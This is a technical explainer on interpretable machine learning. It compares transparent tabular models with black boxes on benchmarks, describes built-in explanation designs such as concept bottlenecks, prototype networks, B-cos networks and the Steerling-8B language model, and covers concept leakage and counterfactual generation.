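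Rudin's second claim is that transparency doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy, and that on structured data with meaningful features there is often no significant difference in accuracy after preprocessing. One piece of evidence is the CORELS rule list, which uses only age, sex and prior offences but has similar error rates to COMPAS, which uses 130 or more factors. This is a weaker test than it seems, because experts designed COMPAS by hand rather than training it with a standard learning algorithm. It shows that an expensive secret product may be no better than three rules. But Rudin also cites studies in which standard machine learning tools failed to beat simple models at predicting rearrest.

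Complexity also makes data-entry errors more likely, a problem benchmarks don't measure. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three.

Rudin's most interesting evidence comes from a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The algorithms' performance on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1%. The researchers gained much more by reading the models, finding false assumptions and faults in the data, and trying again. Rudin concludes that interpretability can improve accuracy. But a developer could also use a transparent model to clean the data and then train a black box on the result, so a fair comparison should train both models on the cleaned data.

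### The Rashomon set

Rudin also offers a reason to expect accurate simple models. For a given dataset, the *Rashomon set* contains every model whose error is within a small margin ε of the best one:

R(ε) = {f : error(f) ≤ error(best model) + ε}

The Rashomon set is the set of models that perform almost equally well on the same data. It is named after Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give different accounts of the same event. The set is often large and varied because finite, noisy data can't separate these models. It then probably includes some functions that a simpler function can approximate closely, so the simpler function belongs to the set too. Rudin presents this as a theory, and notes that different algorithms often perform similarly on the same data.

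The argument makes a good simple model likely, but there are exceptions. Suppose a machine fails exactly when an odd number of its ten switches are on. Knowing the positions of nine switches doesn't help an engineer predict a failure, so any accurate tree must test all ten on every path and needs 1,024 leaves. An additive model with single features and pairs does no better than guessing. The Rashomon set contains the rule "count the switches that are on and check whether the number is odd", which is simple to state but isn't a short tree or a sum of curves. Whether a simple model exists therefore depends partly on which forms and features the developer allows, and even if one exists, it may be hard to find.

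A large set of nearly optimal models lets the developer choose among them for good or bad reasons. Two models that are each 90% accurate on 1,000 applicants make 100 errors each. If those errors fall on different people, the models disagree about 200 applicants. *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (2025) describes a way to search the set of nearly optimal scoring systems for the one that most favours a protected group, while limiting the number of features. A bank could use such a search to choose a fairer model with almost no loss of accuracy, but it could also pick a model just because its explanations look best.

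### Accuracy on current benchmarks

Whether transparent models "often" match black boxes depends on which transparent model is tested. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) cites a benchmark from the EBM software's documentation and concludes that the EBM is competitive with random forests and XGBoost, two popular methods that combine many trees. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger and more independent comparison of 16 models on 51 datasets. The EBM's developers supplied its tuning settings, so careless tuning is unlikely to explain its results.

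TabArena ranks models with Elo ratings, as in chess. After tuning, the EBM scored 1236, an ordinary linear model 882, and CatBoost, a leading boosted-tree method, 1475. The 239-point gap between CatBoost and the EBM means that CatBoost should beat the EBM on about 80% of datasets. Elo ratings are based on how often a model wins and don't measure the size of each win, so the scores on individual datasets are more informative.

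The table below uses AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. TabPFNv2 and TabICL are tabular foundation models, neural networks already trained on a huge number of other tables. They take the user's labelled data as part of their input and predict new cases without further training. TabICL ran with its default settings, while the other models were tuned. A dash means the dataset was too large for TabPFNv2.

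| Dataset (rows) | Linear | EBM | CatBoost | TabPFNv2 | TabICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan default, GiveMeSomeCredit (150,000) | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 | – | 0.866 |
| Credit card default, Taiwan (30,000) | 0.745 | 0.783 | 0.785 | – | 0.788 |
| German credit (1,000) | 0.780 | 0.782 | 0.795 | 0.773 | 0.790 |
| Good or bad customer (1,723) | 0.737 | 0.745 | 0.743 | 0.735 | 0.744 |
| Bank customers leaving (10,000) | 0.773 | 0.864 | 0.870 | 0.874 | 0.868 |
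| Insurance purchases (9,822) | 0.735 | 0.757 | 0.758 | 0.773 | 0.756 |
| Contaminants in hazelnut spread (2,400) | 0.951 | 0.975 | 0.975 | 0.989 | 0.992 |
| Airline satisfaction (129,880) | 0.964 | 0.986 | 0.995 | – | 0.995 |
| Amazon staff access requests (32,769) | 0.848 | 0.841 | 0.883 | – | 0.854 |

On the two large credit datasets, the EBM scores within 0.005 of CatBoost and TabICL. It closes more than 90% of the gap between the linear model and CatBoost, so most of the linear model's shortfall there comes from nonlinear effects of single features or pairs of features. The German credit result is harder to interpret because the dataset has only 1,000 rows. Scores varied by about 0.02 between test folds, which is more than the gap between the EBM and CatBoost.

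The gap is larger in the last three rows, for different reasons. On airline satisfaction, the EBM falls short of a perfect score by 0.014 and CatBoost by only 0.005, probably because satisfaction depends on combinations of more than two features. On the hazelnut data, which come from microwave sensors, the EBM ties with CatBoost and the neural networks beat both, so transparency doesn't explain the EBM's lower accuracy. The Amazon data are entirely categorical. The EBM does worse than the linear model there, but XGBoost and LightGBM, two other boosted-tree methods, also trail CatBoost by at least 0.024, so CatBoost's special treatment of categories probably explains much of its lead.

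Physical measurements can produce the largest accuracy gaps. One TabArena regression task is to predict the noise from an aircraft wing section. The EBM's typical error was 1.96 decibels, compared with 1.33 for CatBoost and 1.11 for TabPFNv2.

The pattern fits the Rashomon argument fairly well. Whether someone repays a loan depends on many things that no application form records, and this noise lets many different models score about equally well. When the features nearly determine the answer, there is less noise, so a simple model's mistakes show more clearly in its score. The pattern has exceptions, including a dataset on truck component failures where the EBM scored 0.991 and CatBoost 0.992.

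Foundation models have improved since TabArena's first release. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 methods on 14 loan-default datasets. The average AUC was 0.715 for logistic regression, 0.750 for CatBoost and 0.764 for TabPFN-3. The newest foundation models showed the largest gains when data was scarce or defaults were rare. The study did not include an EBM or a single decision tree. If an EBM recovered nine-tenths of the gap between logistic regression and CatBoost, as it did on TabArena's two large credit datasets, its AUC would be a little under 0.02 below TabPFN-3's. This is an extrapolation, so a lender should measure the gap on its own data.

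A lender needs accurate default probabilities as well as accurate ranking. TabPFN-3 underestimated the average default rate on all 14 datasets, by a mean of 1.42 percentage points, while logistic regression was off by only 0.08. On 10,000 loans, an error of 1.42 points means 142 defaults that the bank didn't expect. Recalibration can correct this, but a bank that checked only AUC, which measures ranking, wouldn't know it was needed.

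These models are more accurate, but they are also opaque. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) finds some interpretable structure inside TabPFN, but says that understanding of how such models reach their predictions is still very limited.

Rudin's second claim therefore holds up well for additive models on ordinary records about people, and less well for linear models or for data with strong interactions. Both conclusions call for further caution because Erickson and colleagues tested the datasets as they found them, and acknowledge that better features could change the ranking. Rudin says transparent models make it easier to improve features.

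### Measuring the cost on one's own data

Rudin suggests requiring organisations that introduce a black-box model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A developer can produce this figure in a few days, provided the comparison is fair.

1. **Choose the measure and an acceptable loss first.** Baesens and colleagues treat differences of up to 0.01 in AUC as practically equivalent. A lender could instead count the extra defaults at its usual approval rate. If the transparent model let through 12 more defaults a year at €4,000 each, it would cost €48,000, which the bank can compare with the cost of validating and explaining a black box.
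2. **Set aside a final test set.** If the model will predict the future, use the most recent cases, and keep all the records of one customer together. Erickson and colleagues rejected 68 datasets from earlier benchmarks because random splits were unsuitable for them.
3. **Use the same splits for every model.** Fit every preprocessing step on the training part only. TabArena repeats three-fold cross-validation ten times on datasets with fewer than 2,500 rows, because luck matters more there, and three times on larger ones.
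4. **Tune both sides.** Include a logistic regression, a scoring system, a sparse tree and an EBM, and compare them with tuned boosted trees and a current foundation model. Beating an untuned black box proves little, and neither does beating a greedy tree from 1984.
5. **Calculate a confidence interval for the difference.** Pick the best transparent model and the best black box by cross-validation, then score both on the final test set. Draw a new sample of the same size from the test cases, with replacement, and subtract one model's AUC from the other's. Repeat this 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval.
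6. **Compare the interval with the acceptable loss.** If the limit is 0.01 and the interval runs from −0.002 to 0.006, the cost is acceptable. If it runs from 0.002 to 0.018, the bank needs more data or has to decide under uncertainty.

Step 5 compares the two models on the same cases because some cases are harder than others for every model, and subtracting one model's score from the other's on each case removes most of that shared variation. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) makes the same kind of comparison across datasets instead of test cases. TabPFN averaged 0.854 on 49 classification datasets and XGBoost 0.828, a difference of 0.026 with a 95% interval from 0.010 to 0.047. The interval excludes zero, so the advantage is real, but its size is uncertain.

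Lenders observe repayment only for the people they approved. Both models may therefore be wrong about the kind of applicant the lender has always refused, and no split of the existing data will reveal these errors.

### Problems that accuracy tests don't reveal

A transparent model can pass all these tests and still explain very little.

Transparent models most often become hard to understand because they have too many terms. An additive model with 20 features has 20 curves and up to 190 possible pairs, and almost any term that improves the score slightly will look worth keeping. TabArena includes a drug-screening dataset with 1,776 features. An EBM trained on that data is transparent in principle, because someone could print every curve, but there would be too many to read. Rudin cites the old finding that people can handle about seven items at once. Before committing to a larger model,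 a developer can plot accuracy against the number of terms and choose the smallest model whose accuracy loss is acceptable.

Correlated features can make a transparent model's explanations misleading. Suppose a bank records monthly debt payments twice, in two columns that are nearly always equal. The weights 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 5 and −3 all give nearly the same predictions. With the last pair, higher payments in the second column appear to help an applicant. That explanation describes the calculation accurately but would be absurd as advice, and a refusal notice might name either column as the main reason. Because the test score doesn't change, the fault may surface only when the columns start to differ, for instance after the bank changes how it fills in one of them. A developer can easily check for this by retraining the model on several random samples of the data. If a feature's curve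 changes direction from one sample to the next, the developer should combine the correlated features or drop one.

Some features are opaque even when the model is transparent. Baesens and colleagues reduced any dataset with more than 99 usable features to at most 99 principal components, which are weighted mixtures of the original columns. This is reasonable in a benchmark, but a customer assessed by a logistic regression on such mixtures would get reasons like "component 14 was too low". Bought-in scores cause the same problem. If a points table awards 3 points for a credit agency's rating above 700, an applicant can see that rule but not how the agency calculated the rating. Before training, the bank can check what each column means, where it comes from and how an applicant could correct a mistake in it, and leave out any column for which nobody can answer these questions.

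## Building explanations into image and text models

A bank can check what each column of a table means before training a classifier, but one pixel reveals almost nothing about whether a photograph shows a sparrow, and one word is rarely enough to tell what a letter is asking for. Most image and text classifiers are therefore neural networks, which learn their own internal features. Developers can still build an explanation into such a network by making its answer depend on something people can inspect, such as named concepts, stored examples or a short selection of words.

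### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model first estimates how strongly each concept on a fixed list is present in the input, and then predicts the label from those estimates alone:

ĉ = φ(x)

ŷ = ψ(ĉ)

Here x is the input, φ is a neural network, ĉ is the list of concept values (usually between 0 and 1), and ψ is a simple function, often a weighted sum. The training examples need concept labels as well as final labels, because training reduces two errors together:

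loss = error of ψ(φ(x)) against the true label + λ × error of φ(x) against the true concepts

The developer chooses λ, which sets how much the concept errors matter.

Suppose a bank uses such a model to recognise genuine hardship in letters from borrowers who want a break from repayments. A borrower named Carla writes in, and the model calculates the following logit (another name for the log-odds):

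| Concept | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost a job | 0.9 | 2.0 | +1.80 |
| Serious illness | 0.1 | 1.5 | +0.15 |
| Disputes the debt | 0.2 | −1.0 | −0.20 |
| Constant | | | −0.50 |
| Logit | | | 1.25 |

A logit of 1.25 corresponds to a probability of 78%. If a clerk reads the letter and finds that Carla's brother, not Carla, lost his job, the clerk can set that concept to 0. The logit then falls by exactly 1.80 to −0.55, and the probability falls to 37%. Researchers call such a correction an intervention. The table fully explains the step from concepts to label, but not how the network got 0.9 from the words of the letter.

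### Prototype networks

A prototype network compares the input with stored examples. In the usual image version, a neural network turns each region of a picture into a list of numbers. The model also stores prototypes, which are lists of the same kind, usually taken from regions of training images. For each prototype, it finds the most similar region of the new picture and records how similar it is. Each class's score is a weighted sum of these similarity scores.

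For example, if part of a photograph has a similarity of 0.8 to a stored prototype of a sparrow's wing, and that prototype has a weight of 1.5, the match adds 1.2 to the score for "sparrow". The explanation shows the two image regions side by side so the user can see what the model matched.

### B-cos networks

Feature attributions for an ordinary neural network have a gap that B-cos networks close. Near any given input, an ordinary network behaves like W(x)x + b(x), where the weights W(x) and the offset b(x) both depend on the input. *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (2025) explains that B-cos networks remove the offset, which is a part of the answer that no pixel accounts for. Each unit computes

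f(x) = |cos(x, w)|^(B−1) × ŵᵀx

where ŵ is the unit's weights scaled to length 1, and cos(x, w) measures how closely the input and the weights point in the same direction. If B is 1, this is an ordinary weighted sum. For an input of length 5 and a cosine of 0.6, the output is 3 when B is 1 and 1.8 when B is 2. With perfect alignment it is 5 in both cases. A unit can therefore produce a large output only when its weights resemble the input, and this pushes training towards weights that look like recognisable patterns.

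Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, so for a given input x the whole network is equivalent to a single matrix W(x). Multiplying each pixel by its weight gives contributions that add up exactly to the class score. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (Böhle, Singh and colleagues, 2023) built B-cos units into most of the standard image architectures of the time.

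### Text classifiers that select their words

In a select-then-predict classifier, a selector network gives each word in the text a probability of selection, and the model samples a set of words using those probabilities. A second network then classifies the text from those words alone. For example, the selector might choose "lost his job in March" from Carla's letter. Training rewards the second network for predicting the correct label and the selector for choosing words that help it do so.

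Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) explain in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* that a selector and classifier are hard to train together when the selection is drawn at random. The random draw makes it hard to tell how a small change to the selector would affect the result. The selector may also never find better selections if the classifier adapts too early to poor ones.

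Brinner and Zarrieß avoid both problems by using one network that classifies the full text and gives every word a relevance score for each class. During training, they blend low-scoring words into a blank background and run the altered text through the same network. They adjust the scores until the high-scoring words support the correct class and the remaining words don't. The classification part learns only from unaltered text.

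### Five conditions for a built-in explanation

In August 2026 the company Guide Labs published a definition of inherent interpretability in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. It has five conditions:

1. *Nativeness.* The explanation's variables lie on the computation path.
2. *Agreement.* The explanation predicts what will happen if someone changes those variables. Formally, |Δℓ − Δℓ̂| ≤ ξ, where Δℓ is the actual change in the logit, Δℓ̂ is the predicted change and ξ is a chosen tolerance.
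3. *Validity.* Training has prepared the model for such changes, so its response doesn't just reflect an unfamiliar input.
4. *Interpretation.* The description that people read is accurate about what each variable encodes.
5. *Coverage.* The variables account for at least a chosen share of the prediction, and the developer reports the rest.

A model meets this definition only for a particular kind of explanation and a particular kind of change, so it can qualify even if most of the network remains a mystery. Guide Labs builds such models and offers a product based on one, which gives it a commercial interest in the definition. The conditions are still useful because anyone can apply them to other designs:

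| Design | Nativeness | Agreement | Validity | Interpretation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck with a weighted sum | Yes | Exact | For concept values that occur in training | Fails if concepts carry hidden information | Full, unless information bypasses the concepts |
| Prototype network | Yes | Exact for changes to similarity scores | For scores that occur in training | Doubtful if people see a different likeness | Full |
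| B-cos network | Yes | Inexact when someone removes part of the input | Only if training included such removals | Shows where the evidence is, but not what it means | Full |
| Select-then-predict | Yes | Unselected words can't affect the classifier directly | Yes, because the classifier learns from selections | Fails if the selection is a code | Full for the classifier, none for the selector |

B-cos contributions add up exactly to the output, but the effective weights change with the input, which explains the B-cos entry for agreement. Take a unit with B = 2, weights (0.6, 0.8) and input (3, 4). The contributions are 1.8 and 3.2, and the output is 5. If the second feature is set to 0, the contributions imply an output of 1.8, but the cosine also falls to 0.6, so the real output is 1.08. The contributions describe how the unit calculated the original output, but they don't reliably predict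 what it would output without a feature.

The design of Brinner and Zarrieß fails the nativeness condition because someone could change every relevance score without changing the prediction. It also fails the validity condition because the classifier never learns from the altered texts. Its scores are closer to a post-hoc explanation produced by the same network. They still did very well when the researchers removed the highest-scoring words and measured how far the probability of the correct label fell. On film reviews, it fell by an average of 0.85, against 0.21 for the original select-then-predict design. A review often contains several phrases that would each be enough to classify it, so the original design could get a low figure without misreporting its evidence.

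### Steerling-8B

Guide Labs applied its definition to Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. A language model is a kind of classifier because it repeatedly chooses one token (a word or part of a word) from a fixed vocabulary, which for Steerling-8B contains about 100,000 tokens. The model learns by filling in hidden tokens, and it generates text in blocks of 64 tokens. Because its training includes so many hidden tokens, hiding one is also a valid way to test how much that token matters.

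Guide Labs first had to find concepts. It had another language model tag 44 million passages, which produced about 14 million distinct tags. It grouped these into 80,000 clusters, discarded the incoherent ones and merged near-duplicates, leaving 33,732 concepts. A smaller model then used this list to label the training text.

The concept module sits just before the final layer of the network. It splits the network's internal state h into three parts:

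h = k̂ + û + ε

Here k̂ is a weighted sum of the named concepts, û is a weighted sum of 101,196 further concepts that the model learns without names, and ε is the residual left by the other two. The final layer is linear, so the logit of every possible token splits into the same three parts. After a later stage of training, the model uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts for each token.

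The module accounts for about 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters. Because the size of the concept list is fixed, the module would make up less than 1% of a much larger model, but it makes up 89% of a model with a 10-million-parameter network.

To test whether the module harms models more as they grow, Guide Labs trained ordinary left-to-right models and fill-in models, each with and without it. For each amount of computing power, the company trained four to six sizes of model and found the size with the lowest error. It then measured how quickly that error fell as computing power increased. The models with the module improved slightly faster, but Guide Labs warns against reading this as an advantage because the concept list is so large that it handicaps the smallest models, which makes the later improvement look steeper. It concludes that the module reduces performance by a small amount that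 stays fixed as models grow. All four of its measures of interpretability also improved with more computing power.

The listed compute budgets for the models with concepts in these experiments run from 10¹⁹ to 3.09 × 10²⁰ operations, a 31-fold range, although Guide Labs describes the experiments as covering three orders of magnitude. Steerling-8B used about 250 times more compute than the largest of these models. Extrapolating from the small models gave a predicted validation loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B. The actual loss was 2.72, which is fairly close for such a large extrapolation but worse than predicted.

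The company trained the model on 1.2 trillion tokens and then on another 150 billion, partly to fix weaknesses in mathematics and general knowledge. The table shows each model's average percentage score before and after it was trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Base version, 7 tests | Instruction-tuned version, 6 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
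| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The other base models average 57.8 and used 2 to 16 times more computing power. Steerling-8B scores about 11% below that average, close to the "approximately 10%" that Guide Labs reports. The instruction-tuned version does worse, at 26% below the average of its peers. The peer models also differ from Steerling-8B in data and architecture, so neither comparison isolates how the concept module affects performance. All the peer models date from early 2025 or before and are far behind the strongest models of late 2026. The results show that a model with this design can do useful work, but not whether it could compete at the frontier.

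### What the residual leaves unexplained

On average, the concepts account for 87.6% of the total size of the contributions to Steerling-8B's logits, and the residual accounts for the other 12.4%. The 87.6% includes the unnamed concepts, which outnumber the named ones by three to one. For example, if the named concepts contribute 2 to a token's logit, the unnamed ones 5 and the residual 1, the concepts account for 87.5% of the total, but the named ones account for only 25%.

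The split is always exact because the residual is defined as whatever is left over. Any internal state can be divided this way, even if the concepts are useless. When someone changes a concept, the logit changes by exactly the predicted amount if they keep the residual at its old value, but recalculating the residual as h minus the new concept sums cancels the change completely.

Guide Labs removed the residual from a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, so that its predictions depended only on the concepts. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a passage, fell from about 36% to 31%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost nearly half of its advantage over chance. The residual therefore carries information that contributes to the model's accuracy but that nobody has described.

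Changing a concept during generation further tests the explanation. At first, the model failed to activate about a third of the tested concepts, however strongly the researchers pushed it towards them. They traced this to the validity condition, because the model had never encountered such changes in training. After they added four short training phases that included them, the overall steering score, which combines how well the text expresses the concept with how well it reads, rose from 1.02 to 1.15 out of 2. Asking for the concept in the prompt had scored 1.16 with the model before this added training.

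### Accuracy of the other designs

The other designs vary widely in how much accuracy they lose, as do transparent models for tables. B-cos networks seem to lose the least. Böhle and colleagues report accuracy similar to that of conventional networks on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition dataset, and *B-cos GNNs* (2026) describes the design as competitive in both vision and language. This makes sense because B-cos networks use the whole image rather than reducing it to a short list of concepts.

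For text, Brinner and Zarrieß compared several select-then-predict classifiers with a standard one. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalise both missed cases and false alarms.

| Classifier | Biology abstracts | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.776 | 0.965 |
| Original select-then-predict | 0.753 | 0.930 |
| With a second classifier for the leftover words | 0.703 | 0.955 |
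| A2R, which adds a classifier with a soft selection | 0.654 | 0.955 |
| A2R with added noise | 0.618 | 0.950 |
| Full-text classifier with relevance scores | 0.777 | 0.975 |

Performance drops slightly on film reviews, where a few strong phrases are usually enough to classify the text. It drops more on the biology abstracts, which the classifier must match to ten scientific hypotheses. The full-text classifier's performance doesn't drop because its explanation doesn't restrict what text it can use. Brinner and Zarrieß attribute its slight lead over the standard classifier to chance variation between training runs.

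Prototypes can reduce accuracy much more. *ProtoSemImage* (2026) describes a document classifier that turns each text into an image-like grid and compares it with prototype grids. It scored 0.354 on average, versus 0.278 for a version whose prototypes were ordinary lists of numbers. But with a standard classification layer on the same grids, accuracy reached 62.1%, about the same as conventional text models. The grids had therefore kept the necessary information, and most of the loss came from classifying by distance to a prototype.

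### Concept leakage and how to detect it

A built-in explanation can describe the calculation exactly and still mislead people about what it means. Suppose the model is trained on past decisions in which the bank granted fewer breaks to borrowers from certain postcodes. Postcode is not on its list of concepts, but training rewards anything that helps to predict the label. The network might therefore learn to give "lost a job" a value of 0.9 in letters from favoured postcodes and 0.7 in equally clear letters from the others. With a weight of 2, that changes the logit by 0.4, and the explanation attributes the whole difference to employment.

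This is concept leakage, in which a concept's value carries information that doesn't belong to the concept. Of the conditions in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the first three can hold while the interpretation condition fails. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that leakage can also cause human corrections to reduce accuracy. If a clerk replaces the 0.7 with a correct value of 1, the model loses the leaked information.

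That work measures leakage by comparing the model's accuracy with the best accuracy that anyone could achieve from the true concepts:

Λ = max(accuracy of the model − best possible accuracy from true concepts, 0)

If the true concepts allow at most 80% accuracy and the model reaches 86%, the leakage is 0.06. A model that reaches 75% gets a leakage of 0, even though it might have reached only 70% without hidden information, so a leakage of 0 doesn't show that the model uses none.

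*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a test that catches more of these cases. The researchers shuffle the concept labels among the training images, so that the labels are unrelated to the pictures, and retrain the model. A model that relies on the meaning of its concepts should do no better than chance, which is 10% on a dataset with ten classes. Any higher accuracy must come from information that the labels didn't supply. The researchers also compare the model's accuracy when it uses its own concept values with its accuracy when it uses the true ones. Their design showed no sign of leakage on either test.

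Other measures compare the information in predicted and true concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports leakage as how much more a predicted concept reveals about the label than its true value does. An ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.052, a version that represents each concept by a longer list of numbers scored 0.098, and one that treats concepts as probability distributions scored 0.108. A fourth model scored 0.002, but it predicts the label directly from the image and largely ignores its concepts. A low leakage score is therefore meaningful only if changing the concepts also changes the prediction. The researchers trained each model only once for this comparison, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

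The most direct fix is to round each concept to 0 or 1 before predicting the label. The 0.9 and 0.7 in the postcode example would both become 1, removing the hidden difference. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this approach and warns that the versions with longer lists of numbers tend to leak more. Rounding also discards real uncertainty, so a letter that only hints at a lost job gets the same value as one that states it.

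Researchers have proposed less drastic fixes for leakage, but they disagree about its cause. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025), some blame a concept list that is too short and add unnamed concepts to hold the extra information, while others blame entanglement between the concepts. The survey also lists probability distributions as a fix, although the version that used them leaked the most in *Measuring What Matters*. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* restricts which concepts may influence one another and the label, and reports that this reduces leakage.

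As another repair, Guide Labs often replaced Steerling-8B's predicted concepts with the labelled ones, which can't carry hidden information, during most of its training. When the company phased this out too early in a smaller model, the score for how well concepts matched their names fell from about 3.7 to 2.6 out of 5. But the finished model relies entirely on its own predicted concepts, and none of the company's four interpretability measures tests directly for leakage.

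### Prototypes that don't look similar to people

A prototype network calculates similarity from internal numbers, and the result may not match the similarity people see. *This looks like what?* (2025) points out that some matched regions don't look alike to humans, and that even a convincing match doesn't show why the model matched them. If the model matches a red wing to another red wing, the user can't tell whether the colour or the shape mattered. The most direct test is to change one property at a time, for example by recolouring the wing and checking whether the prototype still responds.

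Researchers also test whether a prototype responds to the correct region of an image. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) links each prototype to a concept and ranks regions by their similarity to the prototype. For most prototypes, the top-ranked region was inside the area that people had marked for that concept. This test does not show whether the prototype responds to the right property of that region.

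Ideally, people would judge whether the matches look alike, but this is expensive at scale. *Engram Memory Network* (2026) therefore uses two automatic measures of visual similarity designed to agree with human perception. Its prototypes scored 17% better on average than those of the best rival method. The researchers acknowledge that these measures are imperfect substitutes for human judges.

People judged the prototypes in *Tell me why* (2025), using 50 images for each one. On average, 86% of a prototype's images fitted a single human category, such as "beak". One prototype responded to text in the pictures, including photographers' signatures, so the model may have been using the signatures to identify the birds. This is useful for a developer to know, but someone has to look through the prototypes to find it.

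Searching for prototypes to remove can be tedious. To create a test with a known answer, *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) added misleading patches to bird photographs and trained a network on them. Of the network's 1,509 prototypes, only 27 (less than 2%) were clearly based on the patches.

When a prototype mixes two ideas, the developer can split it. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) describes a method for this. On three datasets, users rated 80% to 88% of the split prototypes as more consistent. They spent about 6 to 10 minutes on the task. The method worked less well when a prototype contained more than two ideas, because it splits each prototype into only two parts.

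### Selections that hide the reason and incomplete labels

In a select-then-predict classifier, the selector can encode the answer in its choice of tokens. It might select a comma for hardship and a full stop for everything else, and the predictor would learn to read the answer from the punctuation. The explanation would correctly show which token the predictor used, but the selector would have made the actual decision in a way nobody can inspect.

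One way to detect a code is to give the selected words to people, or to a classifier trained separately on ordinary texts. If neither can guess the label but the original classifier can, the selection probably encodes the label. Brinner and Zarrieß describe two fixes. The selector and classifier can share the part of the network that processes the text, which makes it harder for them to rely on different features. Developers can also train a second classifier on the leftover words and penalise the selector whenever that classifier predicts the label correctly. The selector then has to select all the words that indicate the label, although it could still add a code to them.

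Labels can also be accurate but incomplete. Guide Labs gives the example of a variable labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. Every sports article might activate it, so the label would look right to anyone who checked only those articles.

The company's own study of its labels tests only how well they describe the tagged text. Volunteers read the words most strongly associated with each of 100 concepts and tried to name the concept. They found a recognisable idea in 55% of their responses, were unsure in 27% and found the words incoherent in 17%. In a second round covering 34 concepts, people rated how well different names fitted the words, without knowing where the names came from. The automatic labels averaged 3.98 out of 5 and human-written ones 3.50, while names taken from similar concepts scored 2.72 or less. The labels therefore describe the text fairly well, but the words came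 from that text and not from the trained model, so the study can't show whether the model's variables encode anything else. Guide Labs itself says it does not validate every concept individually.

A developer can look for the missing part of a label by comparing matched pairs of texts. For the "sports" variable, these could be match reports that are identical except for the players' gender. If the variable is consistently higher for one version, its label is incomplete. The developer can then add gender as a separate concept and retrain the model with a penalty for overlap between the two concepts. Otherwise, the developer can at least correct the label so that users know what the variable includes.

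## Classifiers that produce their own counterfactuals, compared with external search

Counterfactuals allow a direct comparison between explainable-by-design classifiers and post-hoc methods. This is hard with concepts, prototypes and selected words, which are different kinds of explanation from the post-hoc ones. Whether the classifier produces a counterfactual itself or a separate program searches for one, the result is a changed input that anyone with query access can run through the classifier. Researchers can then measure how often the prediction changes, how far the new input is from the original, whether it resembles a real case, and how long it took to produce.

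### The search objective

Most external searches look for the input x′ that minimises

L(f(x′), y′) + C × d(x, x′)

Here f is the classifier and y′ is the class the person wants. L is a prediction loss that is large when f gives y′ a low probability, and d is the distance between the original input and the changed one. C controls how much distance counts. Marszalek and colleagues trace this objective to a 2017 paper by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell.

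Ana's application to Model A shows what C does. Suppose the loss is the negative logarithm of her estimated probability of repaying, and the bank counts a change of either 0.2 in her debt ratio or five years in her job as one unit of distance.

| Ana's options | Loss | Distance | Total if C = 0.5 | Total if C = 1 | Total if C = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 0.97 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
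| Cut debt ratio to 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 1.85 |
| Stay one more year | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 1.07 |

The search recommends cutting debt if C is 0.5 and staying in the job if C is 1. If C is 3, it returns her original application, which Model A rejects. Someone therefore has to tune C, often by trying several values for a single case.

Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, avoid this problem by requiring the prediction to change and minimising only the distance and the number of changed features. They also warn that the nearest counterfactual is often more like an adversarial example, a tiny change that flips the prediction but means nothing to a person. Many methods therefore add a plausibility term, which favours inputs that resemble real cases.

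To search for a counterfactual for a neural network, a program usually uses gradient descent, which repeatedly makes the small change that lowers the total being minimized fastest. A program without access to the gradients has to query the model many times instead. *ACE* (Guerrero and Rojas, 2025) proposes a way to do this with fewer queries.

### How CounterNet trains a predictor and a generator

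An external search starts again for every applicant. Guo, Nguyen and Yadav (2021) avoid this repetition in *CounterNet* by training a neural network to output a prediction and a counterfactual together.

CounterNet has an encoder, a predictor and a generator. The encoder compresses the input into a short list of numbers, which the predictor turns into a prediction. The generator receives the same list, plus the predictor's last internal values, which contain information about where the boundary between the classes lies. It outputs a complete changed input. During training, this changed input goes back through the encoder and predictor to test whether the prediction changes.

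For each training record, with f(x) as the predicted probability, the three losses are:

- Accuracy: L₁ = (y − f(x))²
- Validity: L₂ = (f(x) − (1 − f(x′)))²
- Distance: L₃ = (x − x′)²

L₂ is zero when the two predictions add up to 1. If the predictor gives an applicant a 38% chance of repaying, the generator should produce a counterfactual that gets 62%. If the applicant gets 10%, the counterfactual should get 90%, so confident refusals require counterfactuals well past the boundary.

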